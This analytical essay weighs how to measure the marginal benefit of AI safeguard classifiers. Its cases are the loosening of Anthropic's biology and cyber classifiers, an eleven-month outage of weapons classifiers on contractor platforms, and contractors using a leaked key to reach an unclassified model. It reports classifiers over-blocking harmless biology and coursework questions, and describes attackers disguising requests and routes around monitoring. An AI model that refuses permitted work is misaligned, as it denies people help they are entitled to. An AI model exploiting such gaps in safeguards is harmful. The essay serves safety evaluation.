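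Under this guidance, developers may test the safeguards together or separately, but in the last step they have to justify them as a whole. That is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because an attacker faces all the layers at once. But none of the five steps requires developers to measure how much each layer adds to the others, so a developer could complete every step with a layer that does nothing except block harmless requests.

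*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report results on shared tests, including their false-positive rates on harmless prompts, which would make the safeguards' drawbacks easier to see. If a company published those results before and after adding a layer, outsiders could estimate what the layer had changed.

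The number of blocked requests still has to be converted into an estimate of harm prevented. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a hypothetical developer could attempt this. The developer has testers try to evade the safeguards, estimates how much effort that takes, and enters the estimate into a mathematical model of the risk from the AI assistant. Running the calculation with and without one layer would estimate how much that layer further reduces risk. The result would depend heavily on assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and how soon they would give up, which tests on a set of requests cannot measure.

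## What happened when restrictions were narrowed or missing

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier that had blocked almost all biology questions on Claude Fable 5. A week later it disclosed that a mistake had kept its older weapons classifiers from running on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Both events give some evidence about what the classifiers added, though the company planned neither as a test.

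### The biology update

The classifier follows written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, on what content to permit and what to block. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then updated the training examples to match and retrained the classifier.

Anthropic intends to block biology requests that are clearly harmful or dual-use. As a safety margin, it also blocks some that are very likely harmless. At launch, that margin included questions about symptoms and coursework. After the update, Fable 5 answered many more of these questions, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so biologists still could not use the model for professional research or drug development.

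Anthropic reported that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, gives the same figure for the drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first measure also includes professional research that the company still meant to block. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85 per cent and those intended blocks stayed in place, fallbacks on harmless requests must have fallen by more than 85 per cent.

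Neither figure shows what happened to harmful requests, because they are so rare. Suppose the launch version produced 10,000 biology fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests, and the new version produces 1,500. The reduction would be 85 per cent whether those 1,500 included all ten harmful requests or none.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no catch rate for either version. "Generally" could mean 99 per cent or 90. In 2025, by contrast, the company reported that its weapons classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of a set of disguised questions. It could have produced a comparable figure for the update just by running the same harmful requests through the old and new classifiers.

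A classifier can produce fewer false positives because it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which need not reduce protection. Its developer can also move the boundary so that it blocks fewer of the requests near it, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic describes both changes in the update. The loss of protection is probably small, since most of the newly permitted questions are far from weapons work and the model's refusal training does not depend on the classifier. But Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and their requests are the most likely to fall near the boundary.

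### What users and professionals lost

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke by August. Even after the update, one observer quipped that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users complained that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and stopped their sessions mid-task.

Interruptions like these can be common even when the classifier is rarely wrong. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, a 50-step task has a 39 per cent chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). So an error rate that a person asking single questions would hardly notice can make long tasks unreliable.

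Professionals had a more serious complaint. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery and faced a backlash when researchers learned that it would send biology and chemistry research questions to an older model. longform.social describes early testing in which cybersecurity work went to Opus 4.8, and suggests that the classifiers might be detecting the subject of a request without assessing whether it was malicious.

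How much a block affects the user depends on how much worse the fallback model is. Anthropic's own tests give a rough measure, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five points, even though Opus models took over the flagged tasks. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 for Mythos 5.2. Earlier models' scores on that test had standard errors of about four points, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be chance.

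Both averages include many tasks that no classifier would flag, so they understate the loss to someone who works entirely in a blocked field. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body and are a first step towards many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent, but a biologist using Fable 5.1 could not get that help.

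But such a biologist could still use an Opus model, and the gap between the two kinds of model was closing. On a later test of binder design, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1. Opus 5.5 thus outscored Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted users. The restriction therefore holds such a biologist back less, but it also has less benefit. The size of both effects depends on what Opus 5.5's own safeguards block.

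### Later loosening and verified access

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards. It described the result as 60 per cent fewer false positives in one passage and as around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session of Claude Code, its programming tool, in another. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeats the first description. The second is safer to rely on, because part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in software, which the older safeguards blocked on purpose. Allowing that work may well be sensible, but it does not make the classifier more accurate.

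Fable 5.1 still passes several dual-use tasks to Opus models, including writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic published more about attacks on these safeguards than it had for the biology update. Two outside organisations tested the safeguards, the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks on them, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These tests are useful evidence about the new safeguards, but they do not show how many harmful requests the old safeguards would have caught and the new ones miss.

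Anthropic also loosened its monitoring. It had kept all of Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, but it now plans to let business customers store the data themselves. Automated checks would run on the data, and by default the customer would do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data kept at all. Anthropic had never estimated how many attacks the storage would reveal, so outsiders cannot tell how much detection is lost through this exemption. The same release did tighten protection in one way, by closing off a known technique for copying the model.

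Anthropic offers verified access to professionals in the blocked fields. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research. A similar programme serves security teams. On August 27, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme. At first, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November 9, Anthropic had expanded both programmes and was taking applications, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 kept strong safeguards in both subjects.

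OpenAI runs a similar programme for selected institutions, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Such programmes replace part of the check on each request with a check on the person making it. Approved researchers avoid most false positives, but protection then depends on how well the company vets people and secures their accounts.

### Eleven months without the weapons classifiers

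According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its weapons classifiers had blocked nothing on the human feedback platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

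The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received a warning. Anthropic could find out what had happened only from the raw transcripts.

It did so with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which read everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biology.

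| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, as a test) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse and only a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic considered the gap very unlikely to have raised the risk of an attack, partly because most conversations were short.

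Anthropic nevertheless changed its February assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the feedback platforms, and the fact that such a large mistake went unnoticed for eleven months suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", in Anthropic's words. The published rating had seemed to rise between February and June, but under the revised assessment it was "low" in both months.

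In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that the possibility of similar mistakes is the main worry. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier catches 99.7 per cent of the harmful requests it reads, but 2 per cent of harmful requests never reach it. It then stops 97.7 per cent of the total. Making the classifier perfect would raise that to 98 per cent, while closing the uncovered route would raise it to 99.7 per cent. In such a case, checking that every request reaches the existing classifier helps much more than improving the classifier or adding another layer with the same gap.

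In its August report, Anthropic also changed the threshold for AI that helps people create new kinds of weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new definition. thezvi objects that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help, and argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it would be harmless. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5, but kept the same weapons safeguards because the model fell short of the next risk tier.

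### What no cases among 50,000 people can rule out

Suppose that a share *p* of people like these contractors would clearly misuse a model in this way, and that each acts independently. The chance that none of *n* people does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The same limit, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies to a layer that catches nothing new. For 50,000 people, it is 3/50,000, or 6 per 100,000.

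Using the 133 million exchanges instead of the people gives a far more reassuring upper limit of about one in 44 million, but it wrongly treats the exchanges as independent. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, and a person with no interest in weapons provides little new evidence by asking another thousand questions about something else.

Even 6 per 100,000 is a high limit for a danger like this. Among ten million users, it would allow for up to 600 people who would misuse the model, and one success could cause a catastrophe. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would require a sample of about 30 million people with no cases.

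The calculation also assumes that the scan would have found every case. If it would have found only some of them, the upper limit rises in proportion:

| Share of cases the scan would find | Upper limit per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Half | 12 |
| One in ten | 60 |

Sonnet 5 read the contractors' side of the conversations, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer, or a project split into many small questions. Red-teamers had deliberately asked for harmful biology on the same platforms, so Anthropic could estimate how much the scan missed from the share of those attempts that Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web gives only the number flagged, without the total.

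A real attacker would also have been hardest to notice in the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have found work at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Staff read a sample of 30 transcripts, which may have come from the 378 flagged in red-teaming. If it did, and 34 of the 378 were real misuse, staff would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in the sample. That much misuse is very unlikely for other reasons, but the sample does not rule it out.

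The upper limit also depends on the definition of misuse. If one of the potentially dual-use conversations was an attempt to make a weapon, the limit would be 9.5 per 100,000 even with a perfect scan. If five were, it would be 21.

### Why the limit does not apply to the public

The contractors were not a random sample of the public, just as the patients in a surgeon's records were not a random sample of women with breast cancer. The contractors had been hired to do a job, and their employers knew who they were. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

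Some contractors broke the rules. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them direct access to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without classifiers to block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic had otherwise offered that model only to selected organisations. It cut off the contractors' access the day it learned of the problem. thezvi thinks it unlikely that anyone used the key for biological weapons, and would worry more about someone copying the model.

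Most of the 50,000 presumably did not know that the classifiers were off. Anyone who expected a dangerous question to be blocked and reported still had a reason not to ask it, so the mistake left most of the deterrent in place. If Anthropic announced that it was removing the classifiers for everyone, that would remove the deterrent too, and people who wanted help with weapons might come to its models because the classifiers were gone.

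Even a few such people can matter. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes malicious users the company identified between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the Associated Press (2026), the company said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified, which does not show how much it missed.

Contractors also spent most of the eleven months using models much less capable than Fable 5. Someone who could get nothing useful from a model in 2025 might get a lot from its successor, so the lack of harm then is weak evidence that removing the same layer now would be safe.

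### What a planned test would have shown

Even if Anthropic had turned off the classifiers for a randomly chosen half of the contractors, the test could have revealed little about real attackers, because they may be too rare to appear in either half. If one person in 100,000 would misuse the models, a group of 25,000 would have only a 22 per cent chance of including at least one.

It would have worked much better for false positives, but the review published nothing on them. If the classifiers had the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of Anthropic's later design, and all those refusals were wrong, they would have interrupted contractors about 66,000 times.

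A planned test would have had testers send harmful requests with the classifiers on and off, instead of waiting for attackers. It would also have continued to keep records. If the faulty setting had turned off only the blocking, Anthropic would have had eleven months of classifier verdicts on real conversations.

The company could still recover some of this information by running the old classifiers over the saved transcripts. That would show which of the red-teamers' successful requests the classifiers would have stopped and which ordinary exchanges they would have interrupted. Like other tests on fixed requests, this test would probably overstate the protection.

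## Does the surgical case support removing unproven AI restrictions?

A critic of AI restrictions could use the history of the extended mastectomy to argue as follows:

1. Every restriction has costs, such as false positives.
2. For many restrictions, nobody has measured the marginal benefit.
3. Doctors have added treatments without measuring their marginal benefit before, and some of those treatments turned out to be worthless.
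4. Developers should therefore remove unmeasured restrictions, and should not add new ones.

### Costs, and what counts as a measurement

Every restriction has drawbacks, but their size varies enormously. One of Anthropic's later classifier designs refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, while the classifier on Claude Fable 5 at launch blocked almost every question about biology. Useful research can also look dangerous. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5 still blocks toxicology, so it could not help with a similar project.

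The people who bear these burdens did not choose them. A woman who had the extended mastectomy suffered its harms, but she would also have received any benefit. A biologist blocked by a classifier gets little in return, because the benefit is spread over everyone an attack might have hurt. This strengthens the biologist's complaint. But unlike a patient who declines an operation and risks her own life, a biologist who does without the classifier puts other people at risk, so the biologist's willingness cannot settle whether to remove it.

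Nobody has measured the marginal benefit of some restrictions, including the hidden limits on AI development and the classifier against copying. Anthropic's researchers did measure it for the weapons classifiers they tested layer by layer in 2025, but they counted successful attacks on a model rather than harm in the world. If only prevented harm counts as a benefit, then nobody has measured the benefit of any restriction, and the argument for removing unproven restrictions would require removing them all, including the training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Few critics want that. The argument is more reasonable if it applies only to the much smaller set of restrictions without good test results.

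Calling the extended mastectomy worthless also overstates the evidence. Its trials could not rule out a gain of two or three lives per hundred women, and radiation to the same nodes later reduced breast cancer deaths by about that much. Surgeons had good reason to think the operation was not worth its harms, but it may still have saved some lives. A single operation could not show how often unproven additions fail, whatever its trials had found.

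### How often established treatments fail a test

A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or lesser treatment. Three reviews have counted reversals by reading every trial in leading journals: *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021), which covers cancer journals.

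| Review | Trials of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues, three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These figures don't measure the failure rate of medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts than an undisputed one such as setting broken legs. Editors may also prefer surprising results, and the two later reviews counted a practice as established even if doctors used it only occasionally. On the other hand, Haslam and colleagues classed a non-inferiority trial as positive if it met its goal, so they may have missed some trials showing that less treatment was enough.

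Some reversals are also doubtful for the same reason that "no benefit" was a poor summary of the surgical trials. The list by Herrera-Perez and colleagues includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In the trial of 160,921 women, the risk of dying of breast cancer was 17 per cent lower in the group offered screening, with a confidence interval from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. The result was not statistically significant, but it does not show that screening was useless.

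Compression stockings after a stroke are a much clearer case. National guidelines recommended thigh-length stockings because pressure on the veins seemed a sensible way to prevent blood clots in the legs. When researchers compared about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10 per cent of those with stockings and 10.5 per cent of those without. Adverse events were four times as common with the stockings. The proposed mechanism was plausible, but it was wrong, or at least too weak to matter. An AI developer's explanation of how a classifier ought to prevent an attack is the same kind of argument.

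But even the highest of the three rates does not justify removing every untested restriction. Prasad and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the trials reaffirmed the established practice, almost as many as reversed it, and the rest were inconclusive. If AI restrictions had similar odds, a developer who removed all the untested ones would lose about as many useful restrictions as useless ones, which is a strong reason to test them.

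### Safety clutter

Research on workplaces gives the critic better support. In 2018 Drew Rae, of Griffith University in Australia, and his colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises why clutter builds up. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and accidents and outside pressure keep prompting additions while little prompts a review. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, another Griffith researcher, who calls this a "ratchet effect". In every organisation his group had studied, managers asked for no evidence before adding a safety activity but wanted strong evidence before removing one.

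Surgery had a similar imbalance. Halsted's operation became famous based on fifty cases, but Veronesi and colleagues write that many cancer surgeons resisted saving part of the breast until large randomised trials supported it.

Two of the causes of clutter that Rae's group identified are easy to recognise in AI. Duplication means doing several things that serve the same purpose, such as adding a second classifier that misses the same requests as the first. Generalisation means applying a rule where it makes no sense, as when a safeguard against biological weapons blocks a student's request for help with homework. Incidents also prompt additions, as when Anthropic responded to the June 2026 jailbreak by training a new classifier against a technique that, by the company's own account, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

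AI companies have a reason to remove unneeded restrictions, because annoyed customers can switch to a competitor, a pressure that a building contractor may not face. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier within two months of launch. The tendency to add restrictions without removing them is probably strongest where customer pressure is weak, either because a restriction affects only a few people or because a government wants it.

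In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020), David Provan, who worked with Rae on the idea, describes a mine where workers had to fill in a card about hazards before each job. He and the managers read a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. Both came from one worker, who had reported the same broken machine on consecutive days. On the third day the machine was still broken, and he did the job anyway. The low count of hazards is weak evidence against the cards, since a smoke alarm that never sounds may still be worth having. What happened on the third day is stronger evidence, because the worker had used the cards to report a real hazard and nobody had acted on it.

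Research on clutter is limited here because it mostly records what people think of safety tasks. Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups and watched work on 11 construction sites, but they acknowledge that they did not measure whether any activity improved safety. *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) surveyed healthcare staff, who often named paperwork and duplication as low value. Staff are well placed to judge how much time a form takes, but they cannot see the accidents it has prevented.

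Even an organisation that removes clutter may not learn whether it has done any harm. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes an Australian project that cut safety paperwork on water works, with estimated savings of 20 per cent on site supervision. The article describes the new approach as safe but gives no accident rates. Work on the sites took up to 600,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 300 full-time jobs. If one such worker in 10,000 died at work each year, there would be an average of one death every 33 years. Several years without a death would therefore be likely whether or not the paperwork had protected anyone.

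### Differences between tumours and attackers

Attackers can learn which layers protect a model and avoid them, whereas tumours do not change where they grow to avoid the operation a hospital performs. A classifier may therefore catch almost nothing because it deters attackers, who may return if it is removed. But adaptation can also make a layer useless within weeks, once people find a way around it. This is a reason to give testers time to adapt, both with the layer and without it, but not a reason to keep the layer by default.

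The rarity of the worst harms is a harder problem for the critic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. After nine successes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is still 28 per cent per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/9)). Counting the shuttle fleet's 24 earlier flights lowers that limit only to 12 per cent. Similarly, a few years without an AI-assisted epidemic are weak evidence that protection against one is unnecessary.

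However, the rarity of a catastrophe does not show that a particular restriction prevents it. Breast cancer was deadly, but that did not make the extended mastectomy effective. If a layer stops nothing that the others miss, it adds no benefit, no matter how terrible the harm would be. Challenger's engineers also had safety warnings to consider as well as the number of successful flights. AI developers can look for warnings too, by counting how often testers get dangerous answers.

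Surgeons could not put back a chest wall, but a developer can switch off a classifier in a day. A mistaken restriction therefore does less lasting harm than a mistaken operation, and developers can reasonably add one on weaker evidence. Removing a restriction is harder to undo, because a developer can restore the classifier but cannot take back instructions that someone has already copied. Because a layer is easy to switch off, developers also have little excuse for not measuring its effect.

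Evidence about AI restrictions goes out of date faster than evidence about surgery. A classifier that prevented nothing on a weak model may be essential on its successor, so a test that found no benefit last year is not a good reason to remove the classifier now. Favourable results go out of date in the same way. A restriction may also lose its purpose when other public models can do what it blocks.

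Some layers matter only when another fails. Provan describes a company that made drivers file a paper travel plan even after it had installed live tracking in every vehicle. The company told him it needed to know where drivers were going and where they planned to take a break. When he pointed out that the tracking already showed where they were, the company conceded that it probably no longer needed the form. But if the tracking broke down, the plan would be useful, provided somebody looked at it.

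Suppose a main classifier fails to run on 2 per cent of harmful requests, and a backup would stop 80 per cent of those but add nothing when the main classifier is running. A test with the main classifier running would show no benefit from adding the backup, yet the backup would stop an extra 1.6 per cent of all harmful requests. A developer can discover this by testing the backup with the main classifier off. The developer also has to check that no single fault could disable both. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one wrong setting disabled both the blocking and the record-keeping.

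### Who should have to prove what

The critic needs a rule about the burden of proof to conclude that an unproven restriction should be removed. Surgeons had a natural rule, which was to choose the less damaging operation when two seemed equally good. That rule is hard to apply to AI, because keeping a restriction may delay a cure and removing it may help a poisoner.

A better rule compares the harm of removing a restriction that works with the harm of keeping one that doesn't. A restriction is worth keeping when *pB* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that it works, *B* is the harm it would prevent if it did, and *C* is the harm it causes. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It expected many false positives but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably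 have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment is evidence that dangerous groups exist, but states with their own weapons scientists are among the groups a classifier is least likely to stop.

The rule is sound, but applying it requires numbers, and those available are extremely uncertain. thezvi's review of Anthropic's August risk report gives the company's estimates for new kinds of biological weapons. Each capable group has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying to make one, each attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being used within a decade. For ten such groups, these figures give the company's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. thezvi thinks several of the company's estimates are too low.

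Suppose such an attack would do $30 trillion of damage, roughly what Anthropic's remarks about Covid-19 imply for a pandemic of that size. The expected damage would then be between $150 million and $60 billion a year, and a layer that removed 1 per cent of the risk would be worth between $1.5 million and $600 million a year. If the layer cost blocked researchers $50 million a year, it would be worth keeping at the top of Anthropic's range but not at the bottom.

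Researchers have had a similar dispute about AI laws. Casper and colleagues quote several people who want strong evidence before governments act. One is Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who opposed new kinds of rules until people understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk also matters for restrictions, because a restriction cannot prevent more harm than the model would otherwise add. They also quote an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

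Casper and colleagues answer that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They also object that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

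The two groups agree more than this suggests. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy*, an interview about the later version of Bommasani's article, describes the article as mainly about how governments can bring about credible evidence. It recommends more openness from companies, outside testing before release and legal protection for independent researchers. It also acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. Casper and colleagues want much the same measures, but want governments to require them. The two groups disagree mainly over how much governments should do before the evidence arrives.

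Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it and include duties such as reporting incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They were writing about government rules, not a company's own classifier. But limiting what a model will answer is more like a substantive rule, and requiring the company to measure the effect is more like a process rule. On that reading, their paper gives only limited support to an unmeasured classifier and strong support to making its developer test it.

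They also warn that policy based only on existing evidence neglects whatever is hard to measure. A developer can count false positives every day, and its customers will complain about them, but it can rarely count the attacks it has prevented. If it acts only on what it can count, it will tend to remove too many restrictions.

thezvi makes a related point about the thresholds at which companies promise to take more precautions. He thinks companies should need much better reasons to loosen such a rule than they do now, especially when a decision that depends on it is pending. But he also argues that if nobody could ever loosen a rule, nobody could afford to make a strict one. Applied to restrictions, the second point is a good answer to anyone who would keep them all. Anthropic could justify blocking nearly all of biology in June partly because it could narrow the block in August.

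### Between keeping everything and removing everything

The simplest remedy is to measure each new layer before launch, with the others on and off, and to publish the false positives along with the blocked attacks. This takes much less time than building a better classifier. A developer in a hurry can add the layer first and promise to measure it by a fixed date.

Expiry dates would help keep unproven restrictions from accumulating. Haslam and colleagues found that reversed cancer practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years before a trial contradicted them, and an AI restriction that lasted nine years would span many generations of models. The expiry date could be the release of the next major model. For milder harms, the restriction could lapse then unless the developer renewed it with new evidence. For weapons, automatic expiry would be reckless, because a missed deadline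 would remove the protection. The date should instead trigger a published review, with the restriction staying in place meanwhile.

Developers can also remove a restriction in stages. Provan recommends stopping a doubtful safety activity as an experiment. The Australian water project began with routine, repetitive work and kept the full procedures for new or complex jobs. A developer could start with verified professionals, or with the subjects furthest from weapons, and leave the classifier running silently so staff could see what it would have blocked. This should work well for scams and spam, which are common enough for any increase to show up within weeks.

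In a non-inferiority test, the developer would set a margin, which is the most protection it is willing to lose. It should choose the margin before seeing any results, for the same reason that thezvi distrusts changing a threshold when a release depends on it.

### A margin of one percentage point

Suppose that 2 per cent of test attacks succeed against a model with all its layers. The developer wants to remove one layer and will accept a success rate of at most 3 per cent, a margin of one percentage point. Testers have to attack the reduced system afresh, because attacks written for the full system would not exploit the new gap. If removing the layer really changes nothing, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating non-inferiority requires

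(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400 attacks on each version.

The multiplier of 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95 per cent limit, and 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. If 2.0 per cent of attacks succeed with the layer and 2.2 per cent without it, the upper limit on the increase is about 0.9 points, and the developer can remove the layer. With the same percentages but only 500 attacks on each version, the upper limit would be 1.7 points, and the developer would have to keep the layer or test further.

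Whether one point is a sensible margin depends on the harm. The figures below are invented, except for the $30 trillion in damage from a biological weapons attack, which is the figure used above.

| | Petty fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to misuse the model per year | 100,000 | 20 |
| Extra successes per year if the rate rises by one point | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Share of successes that lead to actual harm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
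| Damage each time | $1,000 | $30 trillion |
| Expected extra damage per year | $100,000 | $6 billion |

Suppose also that removing the layer is worth $6 million a year to the people it blocks. For fraud, the developer should remove it, even if the success rate rises by the full point. For biological weapons, the margin would have to be a thousand times smaller, or one extra success in 100,000 attacks. Even if the testers ran the same attacks on both versions and found no extra successes, they would need about 300,000 attacks to rule out a larger increase. Software can generate that many, but most would be variations on a few ideas, so they would provide much less information than 300,000 independent attacks.

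Watching for harm after the removal would not help either, because on these assumptions the missing layer would lead to one extra attack every 5,000 years on average. The number of attempts and the share that lead to harm are also guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Testing more attacks would not improve either guess.

For harms like this, a developer can still block less legitimate use without removing the layer. It can exempt questions about symptoms or coursework if experts agree that no answer to them would help anyone make a weapon, because that judgement does not depend on how many attackers there are. It can also give verified researchers wider access. The decision to block the rest, such as much of virology, then depends on estimates that no test of the classifier can check. The developer should publish those estimates so that others can dispute them.
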